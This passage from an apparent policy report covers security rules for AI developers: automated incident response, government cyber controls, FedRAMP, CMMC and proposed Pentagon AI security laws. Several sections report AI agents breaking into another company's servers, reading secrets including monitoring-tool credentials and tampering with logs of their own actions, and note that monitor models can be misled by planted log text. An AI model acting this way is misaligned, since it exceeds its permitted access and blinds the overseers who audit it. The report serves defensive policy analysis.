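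Employees who repeatedly lose work to false alarms will ask for exceptions or find ways around the system. The decision rule already accounts for the harm from each false alarm, but a developer has to know p to use it, and most companies won't know it at the start. They can estimate it by running the software for a month in a trial mode that records what it would have done without acting. Suppose it proposes 200 account lockouts and reviewers find that ten of the alerts were genuine. That puts p at about 5%, though with so small a sample it could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. That whole range is above the 1% threshold for a lockout, so the company can turn on automatic lockouts, but it is far below the 71% threshold for a long training halt.

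An attacker may also trigger automatic responses on purpose. If software locks an account after ten wrong passwords, anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock out the whole company, perhaps to keep the security team busy during a theft. A rival could try to sabotage a training run by triggering an automatic pause, which would take little effort.

Applying a rule to each account separately does not address this danger, because the costs of mistaken lockouts add up. In the example above, one mistaken lockout costs $20,000, so 100 cost $2 million. If the loss at stake is also $2 million, the threshold for locking all 100 accounts is 50%. Software should therefore need a person's approval to exceed a set limit, such as ten lockouts an hour. The security team also needs emergency accounts that the software cannot lock.

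Developers can also match each automatic response to its trigger. Anyone on the internet can type a wrong password, so software can respond by slowing further attempts from the same source. Only someone who has stolen a session token can use it from an unfamiliar device, so software can end that one session and let the researcher it was stolen from keep working on her own laptop. A developer can require two independent warning signs and a human decision before a long pause in training.

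### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need to learn how an intruder got in and what else they reached, and a hasty response can destroy the evidence. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the intruder's programs and keys, and wiping the machine removes the remaining evidence.

The software can avoid most of this loss of evidence by taking its steps in the right order. It can cut the machine's network connections first, then copy its memory and disk, and leave the wiping to a person. Revoking a token destroys no evidence if the logs are stored elsewhere. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised internal service when it took the service offline on 5 July. The logs also need protection from the intruder. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, so copies should go to a system that the monitored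 agents cannot change.

Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder before locking them out, because a sudden lockout reveals that the intrusion has been detected. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this practice but warn that the intruder may gain more access during the delay, and they advise consulting the legal department first. A developer has little time to watch agents that can take over groups of servers within 13 hours. Waiting is even harder to justify when model weights are at risk, because nobody can take back a copied file. If a company suspects that the intruder holds several credentials, it can revoke them all at once so that the first revocation does not warn the intruder.

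### AI systems that run the response

Fixed rules handle simple cases, such as ending a session when a leaked token appears. Incidents that involve thousands of actions are harder to follow, and companies have started using AI models to interpret them. Hugging Face says it first detected the July intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days.

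The models Hugging Face tried first, which ran on other companies' servers, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

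A frontier developer can use its own models to investigate incidents without asking anyone. But like an agent that approves another agent's request, a model that investigates agents built on the same model may share their faults or be misled by text planted in a log. An AI system that can lock accounts and stop servers is also an attractive target. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

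These risks are manageable if the AI system has narrow powers. It can sort alerts, estimate p and propose a response, while simpler software carries out only actions on a fixed list, within fixed limits. Every action on the list should reduce access, so that a deceived model can cause an interruption but cannot open the weight store or delete a log. The response system should run on separate machines, with credentials that no other agent can reach. Responders also need a way to stop or reverse automatic actions, and it must work even when the AI system is wrong or unavailable.

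## What governments require of their own agencies

US civilian agencies must use MFA and monitor their systems for intruders, but federal rules require automated responses in only a few situations. The rules for UK government departments, EU institutions and Australian government bodies follow much the same pattern. Together, the rules indicate which of the three measures officials have managed to make binding, and audits show how often large organisations comply.

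### How a US statute becomes a control

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), every federal agency has to secure its own data and computer systems. The act leaves the choice of measures to standards and memoranda, although Congress did name MFA in a separate act of 2015, for remote access and for accounts with elevated privileges. An agency gets from FISMA to a specific control in four steps:

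1. It rates each system under a NIST standard called FIPS 199. The agency judges whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do low, moderate or high harm.
2. It takes the highest of the three ratings as the system's impact level.
3. It looks up the baseline for that level. NIST's *SP 800-53B* (2020) contains three baselines, for low, moderate and high impact, drawn from a catalogue of more than a thousand controls called SP 800-53. The agency can adapt the list if it documents its reasons.
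4. A senior official reviews an assessment of the system and signs an authorisation to operate, which accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

Suppose an agency tests an unreleased AI model and keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers. It might rate the harm from theft as high, from tampering as moderate and from a day's outage as low. The high rating for theft makes the whole system high-impact, so the agency starts from the longest list of security controls. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online copy of the control catalogue, lists 370 controls at that level.

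Many controls let the agency set values, such as how quickly staff must report a suspected incident, so two agencies can meet the same control with very different numbers. Each agency writes its choices into its own policy, which takes time. The Department of Education's *Identification and Authentication Standards* (2025) records that the department drafted its standard in January 2022 and in October added the MFA rules the White House had issued that January.

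Operators of systems that handle intelligence, military command or classified information choose controls under a separate instruction, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). Most of the White House memoranda below exclude these systems.

### Sign-in, monitoring and response in the baselines

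The table lists the SP 800-53 controls that most closely match the three measures. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is an addition to a control. An agency must implement an enhancement only if its baseline includes it.

| Control | What the agency must do | Lowest baseline that includes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) | Use MFA for privileged and ordinary accounts | Low |
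| IA-5(1) | Reject common and compromised passwords | Low |
| AC-2 | Approve, review and remove accounts | Low |
| AC-2(3) | Disable expired or inactive accounts within a set time | Moderate |
| AC-2(12) | Monitor accounts for atypical use | High |
| AC-7 | Lock or delay sign-in after too many failures | Low |
| SI-4 | Monitor systems for attacks and unauthorised use | Low |
| SI-4(2) and SI-4(5) | Use automated tools for near real-time analysis, and send alerts | Moderate |
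| SI-4(7) | Act automatically against suspicious events | None |
| IR-4 | Handle incidents, from preparation to recovery | Low |
| IR-4(1) | Support incident handling with automated tools | Moderate |
| IR-4(5) | Shut a system down automatically after set violations | None |
| IR-6 | Report suspected incidents within a set time | Low |

MFA has the broadest coverage. The privileged-account enhancement reads, in full, "Implement multi-factor authentication for access to privileged accounts", according to STIG Viewer's *Multi-factor Authentication to Privileged Accounts*. In the previous revision of NIST's catalogue, MFA for ordinary accounts began only at the moderate baseline, as CSF Tools' *IA-2(2): Network Access To Non-Privileged Accounts* shows, but myctrl.tools' *IA Identification and Authentication* now lists it at all three baselines. The wording still allows six-digit codes, which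 a fake site can relay. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, also requires its suppliers' MFA to be phishing-resistant.

IA-5(1) is the requirement described earlier to check passwords against a list of "commonly-used, expected, or compromised passwords". The requirement to monitor for unusual account use, AC-2(12), is much less widespread because it applies only to high-impact systems. An attacker who starts with a low-impact system, as Midnight Blizzard did with Microsoft's test account, could avoid this monitoring.

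AC-7 requires an automatic lockout or delay at every level, but the controls for handling incidents do not require software to contain an intrusion, even at the high level. IR-4 requires a capability that covers containment but does not specify whether people or software should carry it out. An agency can satisfy IR-4(1) with software that tracks cases and collects evidence while people make every decision. The enhancements SI-4(7) and IR-4(5) would require software to act against an intruder, but neither is in any baseline. Secureframe, a compliance company, counts 40 controls and enhancements for incident response in the catalogue. Seven apply at low, 13 at moderate and 18 at high, so an agency with a high-impact system can leave out more than half of them.

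Machine credentials are another gap. IA-2, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, requires agencies to identify each user and link that identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". This lets agencies trace a program's actions to a person, but it does not give an AI agent its own identity. IA-9, the control under which services prove their identity to each other, is in none of the three baselines. NIST last updated the baselines in December 2020, before AI agents were common in offices.

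### The White House rule on phishing-resistant sign-in

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, adds stricter rules through memoranda. In the main one on sign-in, M-22-09, OMB told agencies to adopt "zero trust", an approach that checks every user and device at each request, even inside the agency's own network.

*Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022) required agencies to use phishing-resistant MFA for staff, contractors and partners. Agencies had to stop accepting text-message codes, other one-time codes and push notifications for these users' routine access. They could use the government's smart cards or FIDO2 keys instead, and had until the end of September 2024 to meet the memorandum's goals.

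Members of the public can choose whether to use phishing-resistant MFA, because some lack a suitable device. Agency websites that offer them MFA had to include a phishing-resistant option within a year. Young also told agencies to make account recovery slow and difficult for an attacker, for example by checking the person's identity face to face or over live video.

The memorandum is more specific than SP 800-53 but has its own exceptions. An agency that cannot easily modernise an old, highly privileged system may still protect it with software that issues a temporary password for each session. Young warned agencies not to use this as a general substitute for MFA. The MFA rule covers people rather than software, so an agency could meet it while its software runs on permanent API keys.

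M-22-09 appears to remain in force. The White House list of OMB memoranda through June 2026 includes no title indicating that it was withdrawn, and an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, was still measuring progress against it in November.

### Logs and devices

After Russian state hackers entered federal agencies through a SolarWinds software update, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum on logging, M-21-31, in 2021. It required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage. OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew it on 22 May 2026 because some of its requirements had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

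*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14; Vought, 2026) replaced it. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must show which identity took an action, which data it opened and whether anyone changed an account's privileges. Agencies must also look for anomalous user activity and produce automated alerts, so in principle every agency system now gets the kind of monitoring that AC-2(12) requires only for high-impact systems.

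The deadlines are counted from the release of a CISA technical guide. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* dates the release to August 2026, and FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* gives 18 November as the due date for agencies' logging plans. Agencies had 90 days to write the plans, which implies that the guide was released on 20 August and that the other deadlines count from that date.

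| Level | Deadline | Devices and software in the inventory | Share of the inventory with usable logs | Lowest possible coverage overall | Required events that trigger alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | 35% | Under 50% |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 50–70% |
| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | 81% | At least 70% |
| 4 | None | 95% | 95% | 90% | At least 95% |

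The fifth column is the product of the third and fourth. An agency at level 3 can have 10% of a system's equipment missing from its inventory and no usable logs for 10% of the rest, so 19% of the equipment is unmonitored. Forgotten machines are probably over-represented in that 19%.

The levels also fall short of the memorandum's own minimum. Level 3 requires logs to be searchable for three months, and only level 4 reaches the six-month minimum that Vought sets elsewhere in the text. The minimum also requires alerts for every listed activity, while level 3 accepts 70%. An agency can therefore meet every dated target and still miss the minimum, so a regulator that borrowed this design would need to reconcile the two.

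A separate memorandum, M-22-01, *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), covers laptops, phones and servers. It required agencies to deploy endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each device for signs of attack. Agencies had 90 days to give CISA access to their existing tools or discuss other options with it, and 120 days to look for gaps. CISA can therefore search for the same intruder across several agencies, which no agency could do alone. The White House list does not show this memorandum as withdrawn either.

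### CISA's directives and shared services

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow by law. One of them, BOD 23-01, gave agencies until 3 April 2023 to start searching their networks for connected devices every seven days and checking those devices for known flaws every 14 days. GovWin's *CISA Sets Deadlines for Agency Cybersecurity Vulnerability Detection Efforts* reports that agencies also had to send the results to CISA at set intervals.

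The scan results go to CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which gives agencies tools for finding and monitoring their equipment. An agency could still meet the scanning rule if a device went unnoticed for six days. That may be fast enough for an inventory, but an attacker with a stolen session token can do damage in minutes.

CISA has also ordered agencies to replace specific credentials. Some of the emails that Midnight Blizzard stole from Microsoft contained passwords and keys that Microsoft had exchanged with federal agencies. In April 2024, CISA issued an emergency directive requiring the affected agencies to reset those credentials and review how they had been used. The directive was a one-off response to a known theft, and CISA has since closed it. Neither the OMB memoranda nor the SP 800-53 baselines require agencies to search infostealer logs or criminal markets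 for their employees' logins.

Agencies don't have to pay for all of this themselves. FedScoop describes a free CISA service that stores logs, runs detection software and lets one agency benefit when another detects an attack. The service matters most for small agencies, which must meet the same logging rules as large departments without a comparable security team.

### Where the response has to be automatic

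Account lockout is the clearest requirement in the baselines. Under AC-7, even low-impact systems must automatically lock an account or delay the next login attempt after a set number of wrong passwords. This helps against password guessing but doesn't stop an intruder who already has a working session.

CISA went further for cloud accounts in BOD 25-01, a directive of December 2024. Agencies that use Microsoft's cloud office software had until 20 June 2025 to apply a set of mandatory settings. One blocks any user Microsoft's detection service rates high-risk, and another blocks high-risk sign-ins. The service can rate a user high-risk when it finds their password in a leaked collection, so the settings connect credential monitoring directly to containment. Of the US rules described here, these settings come closest to what a requirement for AI developers might look like, but they depend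 heavily on Microsoft's judgement of risk and protect only accounts in its service.

Young's memorandum defines EDR as monitoring combined with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities", so agencies must have tools that can respond automatically. But it doesn't list any actions the tools must take. An agency could install the software, switch on only its alerts and still reasonably claim to have followed the text.

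M-22-09 requires agencies to begin automating some security responses, mainly for sensitive documents. For example, security teams might detect a standard procurement template and restrict who can open files based on it. Young advised them to run any automated action in a "report only" mode first, much like the month-long trial of account lockouts described earlier. She also suggested that systems keep reassessing active sessions and prompt users to sign in again when the risk rises, but she did not require the new sign-in.

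### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

The UK government mostly judges its departments on security outcomes. Under GovAssure, launched in April 2023, departments assess their critical systems against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, and an independent reviewer checks the findings. The framework describes outcomes, such as strong control over who can reach a system, and lists signs that an organisation has achieved them, including MFA. An assessor can weigh MFA together with the other evidence, so a department with an unusual system can protect it differently. Under the framework, departments should also have security monitoring and a tested response plan.

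Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate that the government uses mainly for its suppliers, is much more specific. It has five groups of technical controls and requires MFA for cloud services that offer it. An organisation can earn the certificate without continuous monitoring or incident response, because none of the five groups covers them.

Regulation 2023/2841 is an EU law that required the Union's own institutions, bodies and agencies to put suitable security measures in place by 8 September 2025. It requires MFA "as a norm" across their systems, which leaves room for exceptions. Institutions must be able to detect and contain incidents, but the regulation doesn't require containment to be automated. Its strictest deadlines are for reporting significant incidents. An institution must warn CERT-EU, the institutions' shared response team, within 24 hours of learning of one and send a fuller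 notification within 72 hours.

Australia's Essential Eight is a list of eight technical measures with maturity levels from zero to three. Since July 2022, the country's protective security policy has required most central government bodies to reach level 2. The November 2023 version of the maturity model added phishing-resistant MFA for staff to that level. Level 2 also requires timely analysis of logs from internet-facing servers, and level 3 extends this to workstations and internal servers. Organisations must disable privileged access after 45 days without use and activate a response plan after an incident.

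In the table, "conditional" means the duty depends on the type of system, the product or a risk assessment. "Absent" means the main rules contain no specific duty, though an organisation may still take the measure.

| Government bodies | Multi-factor authentication | Credential monitoring | Automatic response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, civilian agencies | Required; phishing-resistant for staff | Required for compromised passwords and unusual use | Conditional: lockout after failed sign-ins, and blocking of high-risk users in some cloud services |
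| United Kingdom, departments under GovAssure | Conditional: evidence towards an outcome | Conditional: monitoring is required, but the method is open | Absent; a response plan is required |
| European Union institutions | Required as a norm | Conditional: depends on the institution's risks | Absent; incident handling and reporting are required |
| Australia, bodies that must reach level 2 | Required; phishing-resistant for staff | Conditional: logs from internet-facing servers | Absent; a response plan is required |

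### How well agencies comply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed that August's deadline for the third level of the logging rule that Vought later withdrew. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that agencies blamed a shortage of staff, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information. Storage costs were also a burden. The rule may have been too demanding, too poorly funded or both, and the shorter retention period in M-26-14 addresses only part of the problem.

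Assessments of agencies' progress on zero trust vary with what they measure. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) compared the plans of 22 large civilian agencies with selected guidance and found that only five had fully addressed it by August 2026. A day after GAO published this finding, Greg Bird, a deputy associate director at CISA, said that 90% of large agencies had begun implementing zero trust and were well on their way to an optimal level, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Bird was counting agencies that had started to deploy the tools, while GAO was reviewing plans, some of which did not fully identify the agency's users and equipment or say who was responsible for the work.

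Neither figure shows how many intrusions the measures have stopped. Bird said agencies now need to show that their tools detect threats and limit attackers' movements. The figures also omit the number of federal accounts that still accept a weak sign-in method, which would be the most useful number for judging an MFA rule.

Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside each agency, evaluate their agency's information security every year under FISMA. For fiscal year 2020, they rated the programmes effective at only seven of 23 large civilian agencies. Those ratings predate the memoranda on MFA and EDR, so they don't measure the memoranda's effects.

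Other governments have similar problems. The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that GovAssure reviewers had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, including in monitoring and response planning. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated systems. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022, before the new regulation, that the EU institutions' preparedness did not match the threats they faced.

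In Australia, the share of government bodies at level 2 or above on all eight measures fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. The government tightened the requirements between the two counts, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean security got worse. A regulator that raises its minimum should expect a similar drop in reported compliance, and would need to keep the definitions of some measures unchanged to see whether companies are improving.

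These numbers are discouraging, but I would be careful about applying them to AI developers. Many agencies run decades-old systems and cannot easily change their budgets during the year. A young company with modern cloud systems should find phishing-resistant sign-in easier. But it may find it just as hard to keep a complete inventory, because it adds machines and agents so quickly.

### Enforcement without fines

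Fining an agency would mostly move public money from one account to another and could leave the agency with less to spend on security, so governments use other kinds of pressure.

The authorisation to operate lets one official keep a system offline until it is safe enough. That official accepts the remaining risk in writing, so it is clear who made the decision. OMB memorandum M-22-09 required agencies to combine automated scans with expert analysis before authorising a system, and OMB can ask for the latest assessment at any time. However, the official usually works for the agency that needs the system. Refusing to authorise a payment service that millions of people use is hard, so the official may sign on condition that the agency fixes the problems later.

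OMB can also influence agencies' security through their budgets. Young gave agencies 60 days to submit a zero trust plan for OMB's agreement, with a cost estimate for fiscal year 2024. For the two years before that, they had to find the money internally or from other funds. *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget* (Young and Coker, 2024) later set out the security investments that agencies should include in their budget requests. A deadline is weak without funding, and agencies told GAO that staff and funding shortages were among the reasons for their incomplete plans.

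Public reports put pressure on agency leaders. GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies with incomplete plans. Thirteen agencies agreed with theirs and four took no position. GAO cannot force them to act, but it can report to Congress on what they have done. Under M-26-18, a 2026 memorandum on public sign-in, the head of any agency that misses the deadline for offering the government's shared login service must explain why to OMB and Congress. In FedScoop's *One front door*, a former agency security chief argues that this requirement sets the memorandum apart from the many technology mandates he has seen "die quietly".

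OMB can also withdraw a requirement as easily as it imposes one. In January, it ended the government-wide requirement for agencies to obtain security attestations from software producers, calling it burdensome and unproven, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). In May, it withdrew the old logging rule immediately, although agencies had almost seven months to meet the first level of the new one. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, said this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging in the meantime. OMB could have avoided the gap by keeping the old rule in force until agencies had to meet the new one.

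## Security conditions in government contracts with AI developers

Security rules for federal agencies don't bind private companies, but an agency can refuse to buy from a company that won't meet similar rules. Two US programmes set detailed requirements of this kind. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that agencies use, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle the Pentagon's sensitive but unclassified information. Both protect the government's data, but a frontier developer's most valuable assets belong to the developer.

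### What FedRAMP asks of a cloud service

Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor examines a cloud service once, and every agency can reuse the results when deciding whether to authorise it. The programme's low, moderate and high levels depend on how much harm a breach would do. Their current baselines contain 156, 323 and 410 controls, mostly from the SP 800-53 catalogue that agencies use themselves.

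FedRAMP requires suppliers to use phishing-resistant MFA and to report security incidents to affected agencies and CISA within an hour of identifying them. Its "continuous monitoring" has traditionally centred on monthly scans for known software flaws and a yearly assessment. These checks are useful, but a company could complete them all on time and still miss a stolen session token.

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a faster route called 20x. Companies no longer need an agency sponsor, and they replace much of the written documentation with data that software can check. They show that they meet a list of short security goals, called key security indicators, which include phishing-resistant MFA for all users and secure authentication for software accounts. Under one indicator, companies should automatically disable or otherwise secure privileged accounts that show suspicious activity. This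 goes further than NIST's baselines for agencies, which never require software to contain an intruder. But it covers only privileged accounts and sets no time limit, so a regulator would have to widen its scope and add a deadline.

### Who holds the authorisation

Agencies often use a frontier model through a large cloud company, which then holds the authorisation. The table shows the main examples as of mid-2025. FedRAMP's public marketplace lists current authorisations.

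| Model | Service | Authorisation | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT models | Azure OpenAI Service, in Microsoft's government cloud | FedRAMP High | Microsoft |
| Anthropic's Claude | Amazon Bedrock, in Amazon's government cloud | FedRAMP High, and the Pentagon's impact levels 4 and 5 for sensitive unclassified data | Amazon |
| Anthropic's Claude | Google's Vertex AI | FedRAMP High | Google |
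| Google's Gemini | Google Workspace | FedRAMP High | Google |

In the first three rows, the assessor examined Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's systems, so OpenAI and Anthropic could sell to agencies without an assessor checking how their own researchers sign in. A developer can also seek authorisation for a service it runs itself, and FedRAMP 20x makes that easier. FedRAMP decided in August 2025 to give priority to chatbots for federal workers.

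### What CMMC asks of a defence contractor

CMMC checks whether contractors meet security rules that many of them had already promised to follow. It has three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 basic measures | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 requirements from NIST's SP 800-171 | The company or an outside assessor, every three years |
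| 3 | Controlled information that the most capable attackers want | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

NIST SP 800-171 requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts and for anyone who signs in over a network, but it accepts codes that a fake site can relay. It also requires contractors to monitor their systems for attacks and be able to handle incidents. CMMC uses an older revision of SP 800-171, which lacks the requirement NIST added in 2024 to check new passwords against lists of leaked ones.

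SP 800-172 is for information that state hackers are likely to pursue. Level 3 adopts its requirements for a security operations centre that works around the clock and a response team that can deploy within 24 hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a team that used its full 24 hours would have arrived too late to prevent this. Contractors at level 3 must also use automated tools to find unauthorised equipment and then remove or quarantine it. The Pentagon left SP 800-172's two-person rule for critical actions out of level 3, so a company could hold the highest certificate and still let an administrator copy a model's weights alone.

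The programme's future is uncertain. Under the schedule from 2025, many more contracts would have required an outside assessment at level 2 from 10 November 2026. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* reports that the Pentagon has halted the next phase, probably in part because businesses were struggling with the standards that already applied. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was reviewing many comments from contractors to guide its reforms.

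### Following the weights out of the government system

Every authorisation has a boundary, a line around the systems that the assessor examines. Suppose a developer trains a model and sells access to an agency through a service with its own FedRAMP authorisation:

1. The training cluster produces the weights and saves them in an internal store. This is the original copy.
2. Researchers copy the weights to test machines on the research network.
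3. The release team copies them into the government service.
4. Agency staff send questions to that last copy.

Under FedRAMP 20x, the boundary includes everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The copy of the model in the government service is clearly inside the boundary. The original is outside, along with the research network, because it handles no federal data and stealing it would reveal nothing about the agency.

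Tampering is a harder case because someone who altered the original weights before step 3 would also alter the answers that agency staff receive. An assessor could reasonably ask how the developer knows that the weights are genuine when they enter the government service. The developer could check a digital signature at that point, which would still leave the training cluster outside the boundary.

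CMMC's scope similarly depends on where controlled information is handled. It does not cover the original weights of a model trained without any Pentagon information. If the developer later trains a special version on controlled documents, CMMC covers the machines used for that training, and probably the new weights too, because the model might reproduce parts of those documents.

Government conditions are most likely to reach the research side through a company-wide sign-in system. If one system controls access to both the government service and the research network, it falls inside the boundary, and the developer has a good reason to use hardware keys for everyone. But the developer can instead build a separate sign-in system for the few dozen people who run the government service, and the rules give it a reason to do so because the assessment is then smaller and cheaper.

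Protecting only the government's copy does little to prevent theft of the weights, since a thief can steal another copy. Suppose a developer keeps five copies, including the government's, and a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one. The chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the government's rules made its copy impossible to steal, the chance would still be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

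### Section 1513 and the original copy

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defence policy law, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires and to make contractors follow it. The law took effect on 18 December 2025. The full text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

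The section covers an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. It lists source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software that developers use to test whether the system is trustworthy. The duties fall on any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with the Pentagon. The definition covers the model and the materials used to build it, whereas FedRAMP and CMMC apply to systems that handle the government's data.

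The table compares the three. The last column is an interpretation of the definition, because the Pentagon has not yet turned that definition into contract terms.

| What a thief might target | FedRAMP | CMMC | Section 1513, once contracts include it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service that agency staff use | Inside | Inside if it handles controlled Pentagon information | Inside if the Pentagon is the customer |
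| The original weights | Outside | Outside unless the developer trained them on controlled information | Inside |
| The training cluster | Usually outside | Outside unless it handles controlled information | Inside for the acquired model |
| Code and methods on the research network | Outside | Outside | Inside if they helped to produce the acquired model |
| An unreleased successor | Outside | Outside | Probably outside until the Pentagon acquires it |

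Developers reuse code and methods from one model to the next, so protecting those used in the model a government acquires would also partly protect its unreleased successor, which may well be the model a rival most wants.

Section 1513 requires the framework to deal with insider threats, supply chains, tampering and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It mentions continuous monitoring and incident reporting but not MFA or automatic response, which would have to come from the standards on which the framework must draw, including NIST's SP 800 series. The Secretary must implement the framework as an extension of the Pentagon's existing programmes, including CMMC, and give priority to the most capable AI systems. The strictest requirements for these systems far exceed a baseline of three measures, because they must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security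 systems", the government's category for intelligence, military command and classified systems.

The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment, and tailor the rules to the work each contractor does. Hardware keys should pass this test easily, but strict compartments between research teams are much more likely to fail it. These instructions conflict for the most capable models, for which the section calls for the strongest protection and any delay is most harmful. The section lets the Secretary decide how to balance protection against delay.

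### What has happened since the act

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract terms. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon had to give Congress a status update. The section requires the Pentagon to send that update to the defence committees but not to publish it. No framework appears to be public yet.

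A senator's letter in the autumn also suggests that the work is at an early stage, because a finished framework would already have needed the information he requested. On 7 October, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director about insider threats at AI companies. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he asked the Pentagon to find out which assets the developers consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access.

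According to Crowell & Moring, CMMC took almost six years to get from a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 to its final form in autumn 2025. If the AI framework takes as long, contractors will see its final terms in late 2031. It could go faster because it builds on existing standards, but the Pentagon is now reforming one of them, CMMC.

Other sections of the same act could produce overlapping requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists three. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI used within the Pentagon, and section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including its security. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to produce guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states. A developer could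 have to answer similar questions in several formats unless the Pentagon coordinates the work.

### S. 5601 and the duty to report

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced a narrower bill on 29 September 2026. S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would create reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill is before the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Vanguard USA (2026) summarises its terms from the published text.

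The bill would cover a company that meets two conditions. First, the company must hold or seek Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. Second, the company and its affiliates must together have spent $1 billion or more on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or the company must use a model from a company that did. A defence firm that builds its product on someone else's model can therefore meet the second condition. That firm may know little about how the developer guards the original weights, and could report only what the developer tells it.

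Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue regulations on these reports:

| Report | Content | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security measures | Staff vetting, insider threats, access controls, supply chains, and protection of models and weights against theft and tampering | With each bid, then at least every 90 days |
| Material incidents | Known or suspected espionage, unauthorised access, theft, sabotage or manipulation affecting the security of models | With each bid, then at least every 90 days |
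| Acute national security risk | Any information, incident or development that presents one | Within 72 hours |

After a 72-hour notice, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both houses.

S. 5601 would require contractors to report their security measures but would not set a security baseline. A contractor could meet its reporting duty by truthfully disclosing that its weight store accepts a password alone. The reports could still improve security, because Pentagon officials could compare bidders and ask the weakest one to improve before awarding the contract. Executives would also have to confirm the company's measures every 90 days, and a false statement to a federal customer can expose a contractor to a fraud claim.

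When notice is due under the 72-hour limit depends on when the clock starts. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. If the clock had started at the intrusion, notice would have been due on 14 July, six days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. If it had started at discovery, notice would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. Companies can always meet the deadline only if the clock starts at discovery, but this gives them an incentive not to look for intrusions. The regulations would therefore need to require monitoring as well as notice. They would also need to define an acute risk, since it is not obvious that this intrusion was one.

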